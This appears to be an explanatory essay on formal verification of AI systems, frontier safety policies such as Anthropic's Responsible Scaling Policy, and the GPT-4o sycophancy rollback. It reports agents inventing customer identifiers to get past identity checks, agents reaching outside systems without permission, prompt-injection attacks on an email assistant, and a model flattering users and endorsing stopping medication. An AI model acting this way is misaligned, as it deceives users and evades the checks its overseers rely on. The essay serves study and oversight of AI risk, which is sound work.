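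The email company could make the same kind of exchange by replacing "never mislead a customer" with a rule that every price in a reply must match the price list. A program can check this, and it would catch some misleading replies, but it would miss a reply that gives the right price and doesn't mention that the offer ends tomorrow. Somebody has to decide whether the narrower rule is close enough to what the company wanted.

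Omohundro also denies that a proof about the physical world needs a simulation of it. For example, a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k* has energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *x* is its displacement from the resting point and *v* is its velocity. The energy changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*), where *a* is the acceleration. The law of the spring is *ma* = −*kx*, so this rate is zero and *E* stays constant. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the resting point. This short proof covers all future times without simulating the motion.

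Dickson is right about springs, and about machines designed to have a conserved quantity. Engineers have also had some success with proofs in harder cases. In 2015 researchers published proofs about ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The proofs assume that aircraft respond correctly to the instructions and have no mechanical faults, and the researchers used simulations to investigate the problems they found through the proofs. So Dickson goes too far if he means that proofs are useless outside software, but nobody has found a conserved quantity for the effect of an argument on a voter.

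Omohundro's favourite analogy is bridge building. Engineers use equations and tables that are only approximately true to build bridges that stand for a century. He wants to encode their design rules in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, so that a program can check whether a design produced by an AI follows them. Anyone could then run the check without trusting the designer, who may be incompetent or corrupt.

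Critics reply that the design rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every written rule but fails in a way the rule writers never considered. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice would not stop a powerful adversary, and he wants much stricter rules. But stricter rules need a better model of how bridges fail, and Dickson says engineers lack such a model for the threats that matter most. A certificate that a design follows the rules therefore protects well against carelessness but less well against adversaries, who were the main reason for demanding proof.

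Proof is better suited to showing that a system is protected than to showing that it harms nothing else. An engineer can prove that no outside message will let an attacker take over her program, but to prove that the program will never trigger an undiscovered fault in someone else's database server, she would need the code of every system it might contact. Omohundro says he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and his case for using proof for that purpose is strong. HACMS showed that engineers can protect a helicopter this way.

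### Hatfield-Dodds and the problem that moves

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who builds checking tools for a living, shares some of these doubts. In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library. A programmer states a property that her code should always have, and the library searches for inputs that break it.

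He distinguishes the property people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. For the upload limit, the property might be that the company's secrets stay inside the company. The specification is that the running total never exceeds the limit, the implementation is the guard program's code, and reality is a machine that may have a second network connection. A proof about the code closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation, so a thief who needs one small file could stay under the limit even if the proof is correct.

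His first argument is that nobody can verify the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Even small models are far too big for the verification tools. People can simplify the mathematics by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but then the conclusions don't apply to the real model. This rules out proving a large network safe by examining it. It doesn't affect Dalrymple and colleagues' plan to check each output separately, or CaMeL, which assumes an attacker may control the language model.

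Hatfield-Dodds responds to the output-checking plan differently. If the proof relies on a model of the world, its author has to convince people that the model matches the world, so he thinks the plan only moves the problem. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what the dangers are and why they would or wouldn't be a problem.

The problem does move, but sometimes it becomes easier. With CaMeL, an engineer has to check whether the interpreter tracks the labels correctly and whether the addresses on file are right, instead of predicting what a language model will do with a hostile email. Competent people can do both checks. But if the requirement is that replies must not mislead, a world model would have to predict what customers will believe, which is at least as hard as the original question. His objection therefore holds for some requirements and not others.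 He says that proving DNA harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, which is a good argument against that requirement but not against checking signatures.

He also considers the proposal that AI should write verified software for people to use instead of generally capable AI. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that this software would replace generally capable AI, because ordinary software will not match machine learning at what it does best, and companies will want those capabilities. He argues that restricting AI to giving advice would not last either, since anyone can repeatedly ask such a tool for the best next action and carry it out automatically. The spread of AI agents since his talk suggests that he was right about this.

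### Where verified software has failed

If the gaps between specification, code and reality matter, they should contain errors even when the proofs are sound. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looks for such errors. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even when messages arrive late or twice and machines crash. Such systems are very hard to get right by testing, so they suit formal verification well.

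*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reviewed and tested three verified systems and found 16 errors. Eleven were in thin layers of unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could report that a program had passed when it hadn't. Some of the errors crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

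None of the 16 errors was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, because designers of such systems make their subtlest mistakes in protocols. But the study counted only errors found in three research systems, so it can't show how much safer verified software is in everyday use. The researchers also built a testing tool that concentrates on the borders of the verified code, and it detected 13 of the errors automatically, so testing complements proof well. Chip designers already combine the two in a similar way, by proving small blocks such as the circuit for division and testing the whole chip in simulation.

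Only three of the 16 errors were in the specification, but computer scientists agree on what a distributed database is supposed to do and have worked on defining it for decades. An AI safety team that has to define "harmful manipulation" should probably expect a larger share of its errors to be in the specification.

### From plain language to formal rules

Few people can write formal specifications, so an obvious plan is to describe a requirement in plain language and have an AI translate it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety requirements for AI agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck.

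Their main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of tasks into PDDL. PDDL describes the objects in a task, their starting state and the goal, and a planning program then searches for the steps. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced grammatically valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time. Only 24.8 per cent of its translations also had the right meaning, judged by whether they were equivalent to a reference version. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2 per cent.

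The rule for the email assistant shows how a rule can be valid but wrong. It checks that *every* customer record a reply draws on belongs to the recipient. If a translation said *some* record instead, the rule would still run. But if Bob got the assistant to put his own record and Ann's into one reply, the rule would let the reply go to Bob because one of the records is his. A formal verifier could prove that the interpreter enforces this faulty rule perfectly, which would lead the company to overestimate its safety.

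These percentages don't measure how well today's AI translates safety rules, because newer models are likely to do better than GPT-4o and a planning task differs from a prohibition. The review also reports results for translation into temporal logic, which is closer to the language of safety rules. Between 44.4 and 86.11 per cent of those translations had the right meaning, depending on how the system handled ambiguous wording. Asking the user what she meant helped, but did not remove every error.

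Most systems need more than one requirement, and each translation adds a chance of error. If each translation is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, two translations are both right with probability *p*². That is about 12 per cent when *p* is 34.2 per cent, 6 per cent when it is 24.8 per cent, and 74 per cent when it is 86.11 per cent. At 86.11 per cent, ten translations would all be right only about 22 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right, a company would need each translation to be right almost 99 per cent of the time.

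The assumption of independence is probably false. If a model misunderstands the word "customer", it is likely to mistranslate both of two rules that use it. When errors cluster like this, the chance that both rules are right is higher than *p*², though never higher than *p*. At 34.2 per cent, that chance would lie between 12 and 34 per cent.

People can also check the translations, and reading a formal rule is easier than writing one. But the reader needs enough skill to notice a "some" that should be "every", so the process still needs an expert.

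Some useful requirements are simple enough to avoid these difficulties. One study in the review used a program called AgentProof to check the plans of 18 AI agents whose steps were fixed in advance, and found that 55 per cent broke a rule about human approval. AgentProof can check plans with up to 5,000 steps and branches in under a second, but it can't check an agent that makes up its plan as it goes, as most agents now do. For those agents, the review found that the most mature approach is to use monitors that check each action as it comes.

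Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence for nine main claims in the field on a scale from medical research. Seven get the lowest grade, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Most of the claims rest on one or two studies. The grading was generous, because it started each claim at the top of the scale, whereas the medical guidelines start studies without random assignment lower.

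The review has weaknesses of its own, which its authors report in unusual detail. One person chose the studies and did not keep records of individual decisions. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed. They also agreed that three of the included studies were not really about AI agents, and one of these is the source of the 44.4 and 86.11 per cent figures. The review is still the best survey of this evidence, but a company shouldn't use its percentages in a risk calculation.

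### When the checks block the action

Even if a rule is right and software enforces it, the agent may fail to do its job. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend judging enforcement by the safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and broke no safety rule on the way:

```
safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken
                    ---------------------------------------------
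                                     all tasks
```

Suppose an airline's agent gets 100 requests. In 50 of them it tries something forbidden, such as changing a booking before confirming who is asking. A guard program blocks 47 of these attempts (94 per cent) and misses 3. The agent finds a permitted way to finish only 1 of the 47 blocked tasks. It also finishes the 3 tasks in which the guard missed the violation, but these don't count as safe successes. In the other 50 requests it breaks no rule but gets only 3 right. The safe success rate is (1 + 3) ÷ 100, or 4 per cent, even though the guard blocked nearly every forbidden attempt.

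Sah and Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured something similar on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Their checks intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The checks also made the conversations longer and used more computing power, an overhead they call the verifier tax.

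The invented example shows why this result doesn't make checks useless. Without the guard, all 50 forbidden attempts would have gone ahead, and the safe success rate would have been 3 per cent, slightly lower than with the guard. Blocking a request disappoints the customer, but it is better than letting a stranger change her booking. The low rate reflects the agent's weakness as well as the guard's limits, so judging a guard requires the rate with and without it, and the number of unsafe completions. Sah and Sah also tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and stronger agents may handle refusals much better.

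According to Sah and Sah, most of the unsafe successes came from agents that invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. The rule "authenticate the customer first" isn't precise enough if the check only confirms that the agent supplied an identifier, without establishing whose it is. The stranger who gives the email assistant Ann's customer number exploits the same mistake. The review recommends comparing each identifier with a trusted record. This is easy to formalise once somebody has noticed the need, but none of the seven systems that the review compares on this point covers it fully.

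The verifier tax also depends on what the guard does after it finds a violation. Agent-C has the model replace the forbidden action with a permitted one, instead of only refusing. In its developers' tests, GPT-5's rate of following the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. This result and the verifier tax both have the lowest grade for certainty, and nobody has replicated Sah and Sah's figures. Together, the two results suggest that an agent needs a permitted way to finish the task as well as a list of forbidden actions.

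### What no single procedure can certify

Two papers from 2026 claim that there are limits that better translation and better tools can't overcome. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides which may run. The gatekeeper has a simple rule that a program must never open the safe, and wants a finite rulebook that supplies a computer-checkable certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. The proof that no such rulebook exists builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

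1. Suppose the rulebook exists.
2. Take any program *M*, and write a new program: "Run *M*. If *M* ever stops, open the safe."
3. The new program is safe exactly when *M* runs forever.
4. Run *M*, and at the same time search for a certificate for the new program. If *M* stops, the gatekeeper will see it stop. If *M* never stops, the new program is safe, so the search will eventually find its certificate.
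5. The gatekeeper could therefore find out, for any program, whether it stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the rulebook can't exist.

The program in step 2 can be short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century.

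A list of unsafe programs works better, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe. For some other rules, neither list works. If a program must eventually answer every customer, for example, nobody can confirm a violation by watching, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

A time limit makes all these questions answerable. Running a program for an hour shows whether it opens the safe within that hour. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in every case. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrived before the hour was up would be wrong. The gatekeeper might as well run each program in a sealed environment that blocks the forbidden action, roughly as CaMeL's interpreter blocks a reply to the wrong address.

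Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses an argument from information theory instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses normally have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. Hasan considers records of an AI system's behaviour, each containing an input, an output and the policy that applies.

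1. Suppose a formal system could prove statements of the form "this record complies with its policy, and its complexity is above *n*", for *n* as large as we like.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one of this form, and prints the record.
3. The program has to contain the system's rules and the number *n*. If the rules take 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, which takes 20 bits to write down, the program needs little more than 10,000 bits.
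4. A program of about 10,000 bits has then printed a record whose complexity is supposed to exceed a million. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the system can prove no such statement.

The theorem doesn't prove Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. It rules out proofs that a record is both compliant and complex, and the difficulty is in proving that the record is complex. Compliance on its own may be easy to prove. For example, a program can check that a reply goes to the address on file by comparing two addresses, however long or random the rest of the reply is.

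Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that no fixed procedure can certify every safe program without ever certifying an unsafe one, but no company needs such a procedure. A gatekeeper can refuse some safe programs, such as the one about prime numbers, and lose nothing of value. Pérez-Acle shows formally that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes mainly from programs built to cause it. An AI trying to get past the gatekeeper might write such a program, but it would gain nothing if the gatekeeper rejected everything without a certificate.

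Omohundro answers appeals to Turing's theorem in a similar way. Engineers can design software so that it can be verified, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, the designer adds a time limit and a safe fallback. The email assistant's five-step program has no loops, so an engineer can follow every path through it.

These limits don't justify relying on experts instead. The same theorem applies to any expert whose method a computer could follow, and no expert today could say, by any method, whether the program about prime numbers is safe. The theorem also assumes that the rule is already precise. It is clear what opening the safe means, but the email company still has to decide what would count as misleading a customer.

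## Can rules set in advance keep up with new models?

A rule against opening the safe means the same thing whichever program it applies to. Rules about frontier models are harder to keep up to date because companies write them before the models exist. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out when it replaced the policy's central promise.

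People who want binding rules distrust decisions made just before a launch, while people who prefer discretion expect the rules to be wrong about models nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's policy offers evidence for both sides. It was the first frontier safety framework and has gone through nine versions, and the company publishes a log of the changes, usually with reasons. Most of this record comes from Anthropic itself, which makes its money from the models the policy restricts.

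### What the early versions promised

The first version used if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

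In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how an exception to this promise changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be firmer than it was.

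Some of the rules were out of date within a year. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring a revision first. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one field, the testers did not design their tests to establish the sixfold margin, because no technique could predict it with confidence.

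The first two breaches probably improved the testing, which supports the complaint that precise rules get in the way. The third was a real fault, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. Anthropic found it by comparing its tests with a written standard, so the rules were useful even when the company broke them.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, doubled the interval to six months. It also stopped prescribing tests, because Anthropic's most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had also decided that one threshold was too low, so a model that could copy itself and survive without help would now lead to further testing instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. Version 2.1, in March 2025, withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety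 level before reaching the level below.

### A threshold that nobody could place

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. That was sufficient reason under its policy, even though it had not found that its models were dangerous. The safeguards included stronger protection of the model weights, as well as classifiers, which are programs that screen both users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

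In the same month, version 2.2 made ASL-3 easier to meet. Its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, whereas before the only exception was for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that a weapon-maker was much more likely to get help by tricking the public version of the model than by having an employee steal it. This is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it first had to meet it, which binding rules are meant to prevent.

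Nine months later, Anthropic still couldn't show that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but this was weak evidence of danger. Suppose that every model able to help a novice make a weapon passes the quick tests, and that four in five harmless models also pass. Someone who put the chance of danger at 20 per cent beforehand should raise it to only about 24 per cent after a pass (0.20 ÷ 0.84). A failure would rule the danger out, so the tests were useful mainly while models still failed them.

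Better evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the ambiguous evidence persuaded few of them.

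The rule did work in one respect. Anthropic had to act unless it could show that the risk was low, so it added safeguards while the level of risk was still uncertain. A rule that required proof of danger would not yet have triggered them. But Anthropic was able to meet the ASL-3 requirements. At a higher level, the same burden of proof could have stopped the company from training new models, even if the evidence was just as unclear.

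A second threshold was becoming harder to judge by then. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the policy required the company to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out had come to depend on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

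### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. The main changes were these.

| | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless rivals lack equivalent safeguards | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
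| Security against theft by states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written case at the lower one | The higher threshold only |
| Regular public documents | Reports on particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to the world depends on every developer. It argued that if one pauses and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The company also thought some of its old goals were out of reach, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

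The new promises to delay apply in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Neither applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation.

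Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and some that only its staff use. In each report, the company must assess the overall risk and say whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the reports. If a report's argument depends on the claim that rivals' models would pose much the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must approve the report too.

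These reports rely on arguments that no test could settle. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on models with goals of their own sets out eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, pushed for the change at Anthropic for about a year and led the rewrite. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't.

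He thinks he was wrong to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid causing much risk, but late enough for its alarm to convince governments. He now expects a long period in which nobody can show whether the risk is low or high. He argues that a company that stopped work during that period would look alarmist, and that some of its competitors would see an opportunity.

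His second argument is that people who find rules unreasonable try to satisfy the wording and lose sight of the purpose. His example, though a mixed one, is Anthropic's security work. In practice, ASL-3 security came to mean a few chosen measures, above all a limit on how much data can leave the company's systems. He considers the limit a fairly good bet but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. An auditor could have confirmed that the limit was in place without noticing any neglect of that other work.

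The third argument is the most serious, because it concerns the honesty of the assessments. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been obliged to slow down or stop, possibly for years, if it found that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. His testimony is valuable because it is embarrassing for his employer, though it also supports the change he wanted.

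He gives the best evidence for the other side himself. He believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to misuse. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required results. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into the live systems without slowing them down, somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold the models on other platforms had to apply the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public requirement backed by the company's leaders got them to work together. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

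He also reports that when someone proposes weakening a published safeguard, colleagues point out that the company will have to explain the change in its next report.

Karnofsky concludes that public goals work when they are ambitious but achievable, and that the threat of a pause added little. The Frontier Safety Roadmap follows this idea by listing goals that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet but will report on. However, Karnofsky's best example was a safeguard that Anthropic needed before it could launch its most capable models, so it's hard to tell how much of the effort came from fear of embarrassment and how much from fear of a missed launch.

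The Roadmap's results so far are encouraging but easy to overrate. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met a third almost three months early. That goal was to build a method that finds ways round Anthropic's weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting it. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

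### The critics of version 3.0

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They didn't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release. A real pause might also have persuaded others that the danger was serious.

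They also feared that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model able to speed up research dramatically and the company has removed a lot of material from the public version. They suggested further promises that would put little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

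They still came to a more positive view. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, whether or not this was true. They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

That last reason weakens the case for discretion as well as the case for the old rule. Anyone who doubts that a company would keep a public promise to stop has little reason to expect it to stop without one. Other critics argue that if a policy leaves room for interpretation, the people who want to launch will interpret it in their own favour and may sincerely believe they are being careful.

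Karnofsky calls this worry fair but limited, though his account of the pressure inside Anthropic strengthens it. If people who cared about safety felt pushed towards a convenient finding when a rule was at stake, they will probably feel the same push when revenue is at stake. Removing the penalty makes it easier to write an honest report, but the same executives still decide how to respond to it. An outside assessor would help under either kind of policy, and Anthropic soon gave one access.

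### The threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to keep up to date. It is meant to give warning when AI begins to speed up its own development, because every other danger could then arrive faster than companies can prepare for it. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' output, so version 3.1, five weeks later, specified AI progress.

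Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, meaning that the rate of progress has doubled, AI has plausibly helped to cause this, and the rate seems likely to increase further. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, they advance ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two ninefold advances in a year, which is an 81-fold advance.

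The July revision excludes one case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI's help with research brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the speed of research compared with a world without it, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as reached, since progress might only continue at the normal rate. The reasoning is sound, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

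Anthropic then let METR look at internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The best estimate was therefore almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extended well to either side. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's, which is the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI.

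METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked to her as though Anthropic had crossed it. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's finding that the company's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

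Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR could at least state its conclusions about risk freely. It takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

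On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told American investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend.

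Karnofsky could cite this as support. With no automatic pause at stake, Anthropic declared that it had reached a threshold it might once have been under great pressure to deny reaching. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and companies can be liable for misleading investors. METR had also just published its findings. Either the sale or the findings could explain the admission without the new policy.

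### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

At this threshold, version 3.4 commits Anthropic to work on security, monitoring and outside review, but to delay only in the two cases that depend on competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that Anthropic had nevertheless put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that staff had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

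Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down and that the law should set speed limits for all of them, though stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic gave up its own binding promise but now wants a binding rule for everybody, which fits its claim that no company can be expected to do alone what all of them should do together.

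OpenAI moved towards stricter safety rules after agents it was testing reached outside systems without permission in July 2026. It announced the rewrite of its rules in August. The training guidelines and internal safety reviews that followed extended its checks to the period before release.

The two companies were responding to different failures. Anthropic had written demanding rules for dangers that it couldn't yet demonstrate, and found that it would not keep them. OpenAI's rules had done too little to address harm before release, and an accident exposed the gap. An accident can settle arguments that a threshold can't, but nobody would want to learn about the risk of biological weapons from one.

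Some rules have needed much less revision than others. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its tests, its safety margins and its descriptions of what future models might do, but it has kept a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, because naming the person in charge doesn't require predicting what models will do. Procedures can still be loosened. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised the full text of each Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but since July the company has had to show it to only 200 employees.

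Amodei's 14-day waiting period also avoids most of the forecasting, because an inspector could check the dates without measuring how dangerous a model is. But somebody would still have to decide which models count as frontier models, and which uses of them count as improving the next one.

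## How reliable is expert judgement, and is it heeded?

A company's rules always leave some decisions to its staff, so it matters how often the staff are right and whether managers listen to them. OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and told another that they were a messenger from God.

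OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the four kinds of review that a new version went through before launch:

1. Automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
2. Hands-on testing by experienced staff, known in the company as "vibe checks". The testers know OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and judge whether the model feels right in use.
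3. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on topics such as suicide.
4. An A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

Results from the automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for a while.

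OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' doubts, and it launched because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained this version partly with a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and the A/B test also counted those ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened another one that had been limiting sycophancy.

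Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains why this was easy to do. He estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, most of which pointed the same way. Researchers also spend their careers improving scores, so they trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He attributes the model's flattery to a mistake in training and evaluation, though some well-respected people he knows thought it was deliberate.

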